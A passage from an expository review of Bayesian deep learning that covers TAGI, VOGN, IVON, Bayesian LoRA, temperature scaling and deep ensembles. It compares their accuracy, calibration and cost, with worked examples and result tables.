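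TAGI assumes that each observed target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_V$. A softmax would prevent a closed-form calculation, so TAGI arranges the classes in a binary tree and turns each label into a series of left-or-right decisions with targets of +1 or −1. Ten classes need four decisions per image and 11 output units. To predict, TAGI runs a single forward pass without sampling and converts each output with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ into the probability $\Phi\bigl(\mu/\sqrt{1/9+\sigma^2}\bigr)$ of the branch with target +1, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. It then multiplies the probabilities along the path to each class. A mean of 0.6 gives 96% if the variance is zero and 72% if the variance is one.

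The backward sweep does the learning. For the whole network at once, the update of the weights after seeing target $y$ would be

$$\mu_{w\mid y}=\mu_w+\Sigma_{Yw}^{\top}\Sigma_Y^{-1}(y-\mu_Y),\qquad \Sigma_{w\mid y}=\Sigma_w-\Sigma_{Yw}^{\top}\Sigma_Y^{-1}\Sigma_{Yw}$$

but this needs enormous matrices. TAGI therefore keeps only variances within each layer and works backwards one layer at a time. It can do so because the hidden units of one layer carry all the information that passes between the layers on either side. The target first corrects the output units. The corrected values of each layer, $Z^+$, then play the part of an observation for the weights that feed it:

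$$J=\Sigma_{wZ^+}\Sigma_{Z^+}^{-1},\qquad \mu_{w\mid y}=\mu_w+J\bigl(\mu_{Z^+\mid y}-\mu_{Z^+}\bigr),\qquad \Sigma_{w\mid y}=\Sigma_w+J\bigl(\Sigma_{Z^+\mid y}-\Sigma_{Z^+}\bigr)J^{\top}$$

The hidden units of the layer before receive a correction of the same form, and the sweep continues to the input.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic for a network with a single weight. The weight has mean 0.1 and variance 0.25, the input is exactly 2, the noise standard deviation $\sigma_V$ is 1 and the target is +1.

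1. The output $Z=2w$ has mean 0.2 and variance $2^2\times0.25=1$. Adding the noise variance gives the predicted target a variance of 2.
2. The target is 0.8 above the prediction. The output accounts for half of the variance of 2, so it takes half of the surprise. Its mean rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.5.
3. The covariance of weight and output is $0.25\times2=0.5$, so $J=0.5/1=0.5$.
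4. The weight's mean becomes $0.1+0.5\times(0.6-0.2)=0.3$, and its variance becomes $0.25+0.5^2\times(0.5-1)=0.125$.

There is no learning rate, but $\sigma_V$ similarly controls the size of the update. With $\sigma_V=3$ the mean would move only to 0.14 and the variance would stay at 0.225. With $\sigma_V=0.1$ the mean would move to about 0.5 and the variance would fall to 0.0025.

The original method held the noise level $\sigma_V$ fixed during training and chose it from four values using held-out images. For deep networks, Nguyen and Goulet found that a decay schedule worked better. They multiply $\sigma_V$ by 0.975 after each epoch, so a starting value of 1 falls to about 0.28 over 50 epochs. Later images then change the weights more than early ones do. At any point in training, $\sigma_V$ is the same for every image, so TAGI cannot learn that some images are more ambiguous than others.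 Nguyen and Goulet give this as one reason for weak calibration.

Repeated epochs are harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule, which uses each image once. TAGI trains on the same images in every epoch, taking the posterior from one epoch as the prior for the next. In the example, training on the same image a second time lowers the weight's variance from 0.125 to 0.083, though the image adds no new information. After 50 passes with constant noise, the standard deviation would be 0.07, whereas exact inference would leave it at 0.35. Goulet, Nguyen and Amiri compare the procedure to empirical Bayes, a family of methods that use the data to set the prior, and they stop training when the fit to held-out data is best. Stopping then guards against overfitting, but the final variances still depend on the number of epochs as well as on the data.

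Keeping only variances has long been questioned. In 1992 MacKay, who had worked with networks of 5 to 20 hidden units per layer, wrote that diagonal approximations were "no good" because of strong correlations in the posterior. Goulet and colleagues reply that correlations fade in wider layers. In their example, the sum of $n$ independent standard Gaussian variables is observed exactly, which leaves a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$ between any two of them, or −0.25 for five variables and −0.01 for 100. The reply is not fully convincing, because many small correlations add up. The observed sum has no uncertainty left, but treating the 100 variables as independent, each with variance 0.99, would give the sum a variance of 99. Goulet and colleagues found a related problem when they fed uncertain inputs to a trained network. TAGI gave the wrong output uncertainty until they restored the correlations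 between hidden units.

TAGI also assumes a posterior with one peak. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves a network's function unchanged, so the true posterior has many equivalent peaks, and the one TAGI reaches depends on the random starting values and the order of the images. Training with TAGI took about ten times as long as backpropagation on the same network, a difference Nguyen and Goulet attribute to unoptimised code.

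### Message passing and sampling-free prediction in 2026

TAGI's sweeps are a form of message passing, in which each part of a model sends its neighbours a summary of what it implies about the variables they share. Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues (2026) explain in *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* why older versions handle neural networks badly. Expectation propagation, the best known, approximates a variable's overall distribution and then divides out the incoming message. Dividing Gaussians subtracts their precisions, so if the incoming message has precision 1 and the approximated distribution has precision 0.5, the outgoing message has precision −0.5, which is not a valid distribution. In variational message passing, the main alternative, the approximation shrinks to a single point wherever one quantity is an exact function of others. Every layer of a network is such a function,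 so the uncertainty over the weights disappears.

Direct Message Approximation computes the outgoing message directly, without the division. When a weight and an activation are independent, the forward message for their product has the same mean and variance as TAGI's. The backward message is harder because it describes a ratio of two Gaussians, which has no finite mean. Herbrich and colleagues approximate it through logarithms and prove that the error shrinks with the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, for inputs whose means are large compared with their standard deviations. For the activation function, they match moments exactly instead of using a tangent. Training runs for several epochs, with one forward and one backward sweep per example and no learning rate. Unlike TAGI, the algorithm removes an example's old message before inserting the new one, so repeated epochs should not count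 the same evidence twice. The method is very new. *Efficient Message Passing for Partial Differential Equation Priors* (2026) applies it to a single-layer Bayesian network for solving differential equations.

Other recent work still trains with variational methods but tries to reduce the computation needed for prediction. Now that IVON has made variational training practical, the repeated forward passes used for prediction are the main computational burden. Predicting with the mean weights alone avoids these passes but discards the learned variances. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) instead propagate means and variances through a trained network in one pass, which takes two to three times as much computation as an ordinary pass.

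Their rule for linear layers matches TAGI's formula for independent products. They reject the tangent rule for activations because it makes the mean of each activation independent of the variance. Under that rule, the means passed through the network are those of the mean network, so the variance can affect the prediction only at the end. With exact moments, the ReLU unit from the earlier example would pass on a mean of 0.35 instead of zero. For normalisation layers, which divide activations by their spread, they derive a rule that uses the expected spread instead of the spread of the means.

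Like TAGI, the method ignores correlations between activations, because storing them in a transformer would take a thousand to a hundred thousand times more memory. Ignoring them causes errors that build up with depth, so Wieczorek and colleagues insert scaling factors at several layers and fit them on held-out data, much as temperature scaling fits a single factor. The reported uncertainty therefore reflects this correction as well as the learned distribution over weights.

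## The case that Bayesian training matches standard accuracy and improves calibration

Supporters of Bayesian training base their case on differences between weight settings that fit the training images about equally well. These settings mostly give similar predictions on inputs that resemble the training data, but their predictions can differ a lot on unfamiliar inputs, where a point-estimate network may be far too confident.

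### Why averaging should help

An invented example with one weight shows how averaging over the posterior affects confidence. A classifier chooses between two classes using the logit $wx$, and all its training examples have $x$ near 1. The posterior for $w$ is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. At $x=1$, a point-estimate network with $w=2$ gives the first class a probability of 88%, and averaging over the posterior gives 84%. At $x=5$, far from the training data, the point-estimate network gives 99.995%, or one error in about 22,000 such cases. Averaging gives 97%, or one error in about 33, because the weight is negative in 2.3% of the posterior, and a network with a negative weight would choose the other class, often with high confidence.

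Real networks can behave this way too. *VIKING* (2025) introduces a variational method and tests it on a sine curve, where the method's sampled networks spread apart near the edge of the data and beyond it. Samples from IVON, the variational method described in the previous section, fitted the curve well but revealed little about where the network should be unsure. So the argument depends on $q$ being wide in the right places. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) credits variational networks with growing uncertainty away from the data, but also cites large evaluations in which they were overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. It attributes that overconfidence to the approximations rather than to Bayesian inference itself.

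Averaging should also help accuracy, because mistakes that differ between weight settings partly cancel. If three settings each got 80% of images right and erred independently, a majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Settings drawn from a single Gaussian share many of their mistakes, so the real gain is much smaller. For NLL there is a guarantee. If $p_c$ is the probability that setting $c$ gives to the right class, then

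$$-\log\Bigl(\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c\Bigr)\;\le\;\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\bigl(-\log p_c\bigr)$$

If two weight settings give the right class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their averaged prediction has a log loss of 0.51, while their individual log losses average 0.65. In general, the log loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of its members. But a carefully trained point-estimate network may be better than a typical sample from $q$, so only experiments can show whether the averaged prediction beats that network.

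Sampling weights during training, as VOGN and IVON do, may also help because it favours regions where small weight changes barely raise the loss. Shen and colleagues suspect that this preference for flat regions explains part of IVON's accuracy.

### The dropout results of 2015

Gal and Ghahramani claimed a new state of the art on CIFAR-10 in 2015. They took published network designs, trained them as before, and changed only the prediction step, averaging 100 random forward passes instead of scaling the weights once. The error rate fell from 10.43% to 10.27% for one design, from 9.37% to 9.32% for another, and from 7.95% to 7.71% for the second design with augmented training images. These reductions amount to 16, 5 and 24 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. They found no improvement on ImageNet, and speculated that its much larger training set already limited overfitting.

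The clearest support for averaging came from experiments with LeNet, a small convolutional network. With dropout after every layer, LeNet did very badly when predicting with scaled weights, but averaging random passes through the same trained network beat all the alternatives. When trained on 15,000 images, a quarter of MNIST, a LeNet with dropout only in its final layers began to overfit, while the version with dropout after every layer and averaged predictions did not. With 1,875 images, both overfitted.

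These results cover only accuracy, and the record was later beaten. In Shen and colleagues' experiments nine years later, an ordinary ResNet-18 trained with SGD had an error rate of about 6% on CIFAR-10. Researchers still make the claim about small datasets. Dayton, Schizas and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets*, report that their network beat ordinary and Bayesian ones, especially when training images were few or corrupted. Their design also builds geometric structure into the filters, so the Bayesian part accounts for only some of the improvement.

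### VOGN against Adam and SGD

Variational training had a poor reputation by the late 2010s. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) traces this to people optimising the variational objective directly with standard deep-learning optimisers, getting unsatisfactory results, and concluding that the objective was at fault. Supporters of variational training blame the optimiser. Their main early evidence came in 2019, when Osawa and colleagues trained networks up to ImageNet scale with the VOGN optimiser.

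Their full results follow. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. OGN is VOGN with gradients computed at the mean weights. K-FAC is an optimiser that uses a Kronecker-factored estimate of curvature, and Noisy K-FAC is its variational version.

| Network and data | Method | Training accuracy (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE | AUROC | Epochs | Seconds per epoch |
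|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10, no augmentation | Adam | 71.98 | 67.67 | 0.937 | 0.021 | 0.794 | 210 | 6.96 |
| | Bayes by Backprop | 66.84 | 64.61 | 1.018 | 0.045 | 0.784 | 800 | 11.43 |
| | MC dropout | 68.41 | 67.65 | 0.99 | 0.087 | 0.797 | 210 | 6.95 |
| | VOGN | 70.79 | 67.32 | 0.938 | 0.046 | 0.800 | 210 | 18.33 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10, no augmentation | Adam | 100.0 | 67.94 | 2.83 | 0.262 | 0.793 | 161 | 3.12 |
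| | MC dropout | 97.56 | 72.20 | 1.077 | 0.140 | 0.818 | 160 | 3.25 |
| | VOGN | 79.07 | 69.03 | 0.93 | 0.024 | 0.796 | 160 | 9.98 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 97.92 | 73.59 | 1.480 | 0.262 | 0.793 | 161 | 3.08 |
| | MC dropout | 80.65 | 77.04 | 0.667 | 0.114 | 0.828 | 160 | 3.20 |
| | VOGN | 81.15 | 75.48 | 0.703 | 0.016 | 0.832 | 160 | 10.02 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 97.74 | 86.00 | 0.55 | 0.082 | 0.877 | 160 | 11.97 |
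| | MC dropout | 88.23 | 82.85 | 0.51 | 0.166 | 0.768 | 161 | 12.51 |
| | VOGN | 91.62 | 84.27 | 0.477 | 0.040 | 0.876 | 161 | 53.14 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | SGD | 82.63 | 67.79 | 1.38 | 0.067 | 0.856 | 90 | 44.13 |
| | Adam | 80.96 | 66.39 | 1.44 | 0.064 | 0.855 | 90 | 44.40 |
| | MC dropout | 72.96 | 65.64 | 1.43 | 0.012 | 0.856 | 90 | 45.86 |
| | OGN | 85.33 | 65.76 | 1.60 | 0.128 | 0.854 | 90 | 63.13 |
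| | VOGN | 73.87 | 67.38 | 1.37 | 0.029 | 0.854 | 90 | 76.04 |
| | K-FAC | 83.73 | 66.58 | 1.493 | 0.158 | 0.842 | 60 | 133.69 |
| | Noisy K-FAC | 72.28 | 66.44 | 1.44 | 0.080 | 0.852 | 60 | 179.27 |

Supporters emphasise results like those for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where VOGN classified 173 fewer of 10,000 images correctly than Adam but had half the ECE. Its NLL was also lower, so its better probabilities must have outweighed the extra mistakes. On ImageNet, VOGN came within 0.41 points of SGD's accuracy and cut ECE from 0.067 to 0.029. Osawa and colleagues count VOGN as best or tied for best on 10 of the 15 NLL, ECE and AUROC comparisons, treating very close values as ties, such as VOGN's NLL of 0.938 on LeNet-5 against Adam's 0.937.

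MC dropout's results were less consistent. It had the best accuracy on AlexNet and the worst on ResNet-18, where its ECE was twice Adam's. The calibration curves show that Adam was consistently overconfident, while MC dropout was usually underconfident on CIFAR-10. Osawa and colleagues attribute this underconfidence to too much noise. On ImageNet, MC dropout had the lowest ECE, 0.012, but they say this required "an excessively tuned dropout rate".

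Adam's ECE and AUROC are identical for AlexNet with and without augmented images, although accuracy and NLL differ, so one of the entries is probably a mistake. An overconfident network with 73.59% accuracy and an ECE of 0.262 would need an average confidence of about 99.8%, which is higher than the 97.92% accuracy Adam reached on the training images. The AlexNet comparison with augmentation is therefore weak evidence of how much VOGN improved calibration.

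VOGN also has a tradeoff between accuracy and resistance to overfitting. When Osawa and colleagues raised the prior variance tenfold on ImageNet, validation accuracy improved, but the gap between training and validation accuracy grew from 2.29 to 6.38 points. With a wide enough prior, VOGN reached solutions much like those of ordinary training.

At the listed rates, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took about 32 minutes with Adam and 2 hours 23 minutes with VOGN. Training on ImageNet with 128 GPUs took about 66 minutes with SGD and 114 minutes with VOGN. Bayes by Backprop ran as a single process while the other methods used several, so its time per epoch is not comparable with theirs.

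Osawa and colleagues also tested whether VOGN kept other advantages that Bayesian theory predicts. On Permuted MNIST, a network learns ten versions of the digits one after another, each with its pixels shuffled differently, without forgetting the earlier ones. VOGN did at least as well as an older variational method, with 100 epochs per task instead of 800, and far better than a popular non-variational method. On unfamiliar images, VOGN's predictions with ResNet-18 were suitably uncertain, but the summary scores gave no clear ranking across networks.

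### IVON on ImageNet and GPT-2

Shen and colleagues compared IVON with SGD and with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a network of about 26 million weights, IVON reached 77.46% accuracy, against 76.63% for SGD and 75.16% for AdamW. Its NLL was 0.869, against 0.917 for SGD and 1.018 for AdamW, and its ECE was 0.022, against 0.038 for SGD and 0.066 for AdamW. The IVON results used the averaged predictions of 64 sampled networks.

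They also scored IVON's mean weights alone, which makes it possible to separate the effect of training from the effect of averaging:

| Data and network | Accuracy (%): SGD | IVON, mean only | IVON, averaged | ECE: SGD | IVON, mean only | IVON, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.63 | 77.30 | 77.46 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 61.39 | 62.41 | 62.68 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
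| TinyImageNet, PreResNet-110 | 59.39 | 60.85 | 61.25 | 0.176 | 0.053 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.46 | 74.51 | 75.14 | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-110 | 74.19 | 75.23 | 75.81 | 0.137 | 0.136 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 91.86 | 92.53 | 92.71 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.008 |

In five of the six rows, most of the accuracy gain came from the mean weights alone. But in every row except one, the mean weights were calibrated about as badly as SGD's network or worse, and most of the calibration improvement came from averaging predictions across weight settings. This fits the supporters' theory well, since averaging lets disagreement between weight settings lower confidence.

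On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, two other Bayesian methods, VOGN and MC dropout, matched IVON's ECE of 0.008, with accuracies of 92.37% and 91.85% respectively. Osawa and colleagues measured a much higher ECE of 0.166 for MC dropout on ResNet-18, so its calibration depends heavily on the network and the settings.

A deep ensemble (several ordinary networks trained from different random starts, with their predictions averaged) did better than any single Bayesian network. An ensemble of five SGD networks reached 93.57% accuracy and an NLL of 0.198. Shen and colleagues then trained an ensemble of five IVON networks, which reached 94.37% and 0.179, though its ECE was 0.029, higher than the SGD ensemble's 0.014. An earlier version of this ensemble method won both tracks of a 2021 competition on approximate Bayesian inference, which scored entries by how closely they matched a reference posterior that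 took a great deal of computation to produce.

IVON's results depend on its settings, including the starting value for its estimate of curvature, which controls how noisy the weights are early in training. On ResNet-20, starting values between 0.1 and 5 all gave over 92% accuracy, but ECE ranged from 0.007 to 0.039. A starting value of 0.001 gave the lowest ECE in the test, 0.0033, but accuracy was 9.89%, no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues add that IVON does not work well with batch normalisation.

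IVON was also the first variational method to train language models of this size from scratch. Shen and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI design from 2019, on about 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, for which lower is better:

| GPT-2 size | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 18.1 | 17.9 |
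| 355 million weights | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million weights | 13.0 | 12.6 |

The largest improvement gave the correct next token about 3% more probability on geometric average. Averaging more than eight sampled models lowered perplexity further. Training took 19% longer than with AdamW for the middle model and 23% longer for the smallest. Shen and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to unoptimised code.

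Their results for fine-tuning, where an already trained model learns a new task, are weaker. With the language model DeBERTa, IVON beat their own AdamW runs on six of eight tasks, but an earlier paper had published AdamW scores that equal or exceed IVON's on all eight. Shen and colleagues report that they could not reproduce those scores.

### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests at scale apply Bayesian methods to a small part of a large pretrained model. The usual approach is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, on six question-answering datasets. They compared IVON with AdamW, with a Laplace approximation, and with BLoB, a version of Bayes by Backprop for LoRA.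 The averages over the six datasets were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (percentage points) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, mean only | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, averaged | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean only | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, averaged | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

Every Bayesian method in the table was much better calibrated than AdamW. IVON was also more accurate, though the methods with the best calibration lost some accuracy. After training, Cong and colleagues set the 10% of added weights with the highest variance to zero, and they found that this visibly improved calibration. IVON's lead over AdamW therefore reflects the pruning as well as the averaging. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, their IVON version of Qwen-2.5-3B solved 68.69%, against 66.87% with AdamW, when each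 took a majority vote over 32 answers.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests its method on models as large as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights but uses about three billion for each token. On a set of mathematics problems, the method lowered NLL and ECE without reducing accuracy. On a 14-billion-weight model, it had lower NLL and ECE than every alternative tested, including temperature scaling and BLoB, and raised accuracy to 51.1%.

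*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) fits a factorised Gaussian over the roughly 305 million weights of a vision transformer. It centres the prior on publicly available pretrained weights because training such a network from scratch is very difficult. On four small image datasets, the method had lower error and better uncertainty scores than MC dropout, a Laplace approximation and a sampling method. All three of these are also Bayesian, so the comparison supports this form of variational inference more than it supports Bayesian training in general.

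Progress on training from scratch has been slower. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) adds a correction to IVON that lowered the perplexity of the 125-million-weight GPT-2. But the correction needed extra gradient computations, and tripling the batch size instead gave similar results for the same compute.

Some supporters think better averaging is the most promising direction. *Position* (2026), which calls for a return to sampling methods, cites recent work in which small ensembles beat much larger deep ensembles. Each member of the small ensembles explores the posterior around its own solution instead of contributing a single network. The paper also suggests weighting samples by quality instead of equally.

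### What the results would mean if they held up

At face value, these experiments show that variational training can match the accuracy of ordinary training on standard image benchmarks and sometimes exceed it. IVON would classify about 415 more of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly than SGD. Averaging predictions over IVON's samples reduced ECE by 42% to 86% compared with SGD across the six image tests above. IVON would add modest training time, VOGN would add considerably more, and each prediction would need many forward passes.

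Supporters think a Bayesian method can be worth using even if it does not win on accuracy. In *Position*, 25 researchers argue that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning and that the field concentrates too much on predictive accuracy with large image and language datasets (Papamarkou, Skoularidou et al., 2024). They want more attention to uncertainty, active learning (where a model chooses which examples to have labelled), continual learning and scientific data. They acknowledge that Bayesian methods still face obstacles and propose combining them with large pretrained models, as the LoRA experiments have since done.

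In a reflection on that paper published by Neptune (2025), a machine-learning software company, one of the paper's authors retells the computer scientist Michael Jordan's account of a faulty AI prediction that might have led to the loss of his unborn daughter. The system had appeared to perform well during development, and the author attributes such cases directly to judging models by accuracy alone. On this view, cutting the calibration error by more than half outweighs VOGN's loss of 0.41 points of ImageNet accuracy relative to SGD.

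## The case that a well-tuned standard network does as well for less

Sceptics of Bayesian training can accept that ordinary networks are often overconfident and that averaging predictions helps, but they argue that neither reducing overconfidence nor averaging requires a distribution over weights. Fitting one parameter after training removes most of the overconfidence, and the predictions of a few separately trained ordinary networks can be averaged.

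### Temperature scaling

The first half of the argument rests on temperature scaling. If $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ for image $i$, the corrected confidence is

$$\hat q_i=\max_k\frac{e^{z_{ik}/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_{ij}/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a single positive number for the whole network. A value above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a value below 1 moves them further apart. Guo and colleagues freeze the trained weights and choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out images.

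As an invented two-class example of fitting the temperature, suppose the larger logit exceeds the smaller by 4 in each of 100 held-out images. The network's confidence is then 98.2% on every image, but only 85 predictions are right. NLL is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, which requires $4/T=\log(0.85/0.15)=1.73$, so $T=2.31$. This lowers NLL on these images from 0.618 to 0.423. The same temperature is then applied to every later image. If an image's logits differ by 2, confidence drops from 88.1% to 70.4%, whether or not the network is right on 70.4% of such images.

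The correction worked well on the networks that Guo and colleagues tested. ECE below is in percentage points, over 15 bins:

| Data and network | Error (%) | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 6.21 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.329 | 0.210 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 | 44.92 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 1.664 | 1.656 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 27.83 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.498 | 1.044 |
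| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 22.57 | 6.28 | 1.99 | 0.934 | 0.889 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 22.31 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 0.896 | 0.866 |

ECE fell by 58% to 92% in these five cases. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, IVON reduced ECE by 42% to 86% relative to SGD. The networks differ, so this is not a direct comparison, but it shows that fitting one number, which takes a fraction of a second, can produce improvements of the size that supporters of Bayesian training report.

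Guo and colleagues also tried more flexible corrections, including vector scaling, which multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds an offset. They found that the fitted factors were nearly identical for all classes and concluded that the miscalibration of these networks is close to one-dimensional, meaning that the networks are overconfident in much the same way for every class.

Osawa and colleagues, by contrast, include no temperature-scaled Adam network in their full results. They show that VOGN was better calibrated than uncorrected Adam, but not how much of that advantage temperature scaling would have removed.

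### Deep ensembles

Temperature scaling does not change accuracy. The usual way to improve both predictions and confidence estimates is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed as a non-Bayesian alternative in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. By default, they train five copies of a network on the whole training set, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the data. Training each copy on its own random resample of the data, a standard technique with other kinds of model, gave worse results because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The method also includes optional training on adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to raise the loss. On house-number photographs, this step helped less as the ensemble grew.

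On ImageNet, with a network called Inception, they obtained:

| Networks averaged | Error (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.17 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.46 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 19.71 | 0.836 |
| 5 | 19.10 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.68 | 0.789 |

Going from one network to two gives almost half the improvement of going from one to ten. On MNIST and the house-number dataset, ensembles also beat MC dropout in accuracy, NLL and Brier score when both use the same number of forward passes.

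An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training computation and storage of a single network, and five forward passes per image. Whether that is less than a Bayesian network needs depends on the Bayesian method. VOGN took 4.4 times as long per epoch as Adam on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, so four Adam networks would have taken less time to train than one VOGN network. IVON takes about as much computation to train as a single ordinary network, and therefore less than the ensemble. But the ensemble needs less computation for prediction than IVON did for its best ImageNet results, which averaged 64 sampled networks. A temperature-scaled single network needs less computation than any of these for both training and prediction.

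### How many networks is a posterior worth?

The most direct test of the sceptics' case is *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020), which compared Bayesian and other averaging methods with deep ensembles after fitting the best temperature for each method. The study split the test images in half at random, fitted the temperature on one half, scored the method on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated, averaging the results over five such splits. For comparison, it trained 128 copies of each of four network designs on CIFAR-10, another 128 of each on CIFAR-100, and 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

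They then asked how large a deep ensemble has to be to match a given method. If $\mathrm{CLL}_m(k)$ is the average log-likelihood, after temperature scaling, of method $m$ with $k$ sampled networks, the deep ensemble equivalent is

$$\mathrm{DEE}_m(k)=\min\{\,l\ge1:\ \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{ensemble}}(l)\ge \mathrm{CLL}_m(k)\,\}$$

with values between whole numbers filled in by linear interpolation. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, ten samples from SWAG gave a scaled NLL of 0.105, which corresponds to an ensemble of 2.5 networks.

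The scores for 100 samples, or 100 forward passes per image, were:

| Method | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG16, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensembles | 33.8 | 100.0 | 26.8 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 10.5 | 4.1 | 28.2 |
| SWAG | 4.6 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| Variational inference | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Laplace, Kronecker-factored | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| MC dropout | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| One network | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

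Snapshot ensembles save the weights at the end of each of many learning-rate cycles within one long training run. Cyclical SGLD follows a similar schedule but adds random noise to the updates, so the saved weights approximate samples from the posterior. Both methods visit several separate regions of good solutions, and both do far better than methods that stay in one. A hundred passes of MC dropout performed about as well as one ordinary network, or slightly better. On CIFAR-10, Ashukha and colleagues found that a single scaled network performed nearly as well as dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation on three of the four architectures, the exception being VGG.

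The score of 100 for snapshot ensembles on WideResNet is suspicious, as they acknowledge. The members of the deep ensemble probably had not trained for long enough, which would make it too weak a baseline for that architecture.

The variational row should also be read with caution. To prevent underfitting, Ashukha and colleagues started the method from a trained ordinary network and, on the CIFAR datasets, multiplied most of the KL penalty by 0.0001 or less, where standard Bayesian inference would use 1. The result is a factorised Gaussian with very little pressure towards the posterior. The method also predates IVON by four years, and the 2020 results gave no reason to expect IVON's accuracy gains over SGD. But an ensemble still did better than a single posterior, as five SGD networks combined were more accurate on CIFAR-10 than one averaged IVON network.

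A single network can also benefit from averaging. Ashukha and colleagues averaged one network's predictions over ten randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each test image. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, this cut the error rate from 4.52% to 4.08% and the scaled NLL from 0.144 to 0.128. Averaging ten networks sampled from the variational posterior, without altering the images, gave 4.66% and 0.146. When each sampled network was given its own altered copy, the scaled NLL improved to 0.135 for variational inference and 0.132 for the Laplace approximation, both still worse than the ordinary network's 0.128.

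### Larger networks and calibration

Part of the appeal of Bayesian training came from a finding by Guo and colleagues that deeper and wider networks had higher ECE, which suggested that ordinary training would produce worse-calibrated networks as they grew larger and more accurate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* contradicted much of that belief in 2021. Its data cover 180 image classifiers from 16 families, none chosen for calibration. Two designs without convolutions were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated: vision transformers, which adapt an architecture originally built for language, and MLP-Mixer, which consists of fully connected layers.

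Minderer and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on a fifth of ImageNet's validation images and measured calibration on the rest. The newest designs remained better calibrated than older ones, so their advantage was not only a better overall level of confidence. Within most families, the larger models still had slightly higher ECE on familiar images, though they also made fewer mistakes. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. Versions of one ResNet design pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after scaling. Architecture is therefore the most likely explanation for the newer designs' better calibration, though Minderer and colleagues only suggest this.

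An ordinary network can be both accurate and well calibrated, so keeping one set of weights does not inevitably cause miscalibration. This removes one argument for Bayesian training, but the results for these 180 models include no comparison with it, so they cannot show whether a distribution over a vision transformer's weights would improve the model further.

Minderer and colleagues also asked whether accuracy or calibration matters more when a system may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. They compared two networks, one with an error rate lower by 8 percentage points and the other with an ECE lower by 0.9 points. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at all abstention rates up to 70%. This is sometimes a good reason to prefer accuracy, but it does not transfer to VOGN on ImageNet, where the loss in accuracy was only 0.41 points and the improvement in ECE was 3.8 points.

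### Corrections after training, as of 2026

Temperature scaling is no longer the best correction available. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, May 2026) applied dozens of corrections to saved predictions from trained classifiers. Each experiment pairs a model with a dataset, fits a correction to the model's predictions on validation data, and measures on test data whether it helped.

| Data | Models | Datasets | Experiments |
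|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, classical models, two classes | 8 | 104 | 832 |
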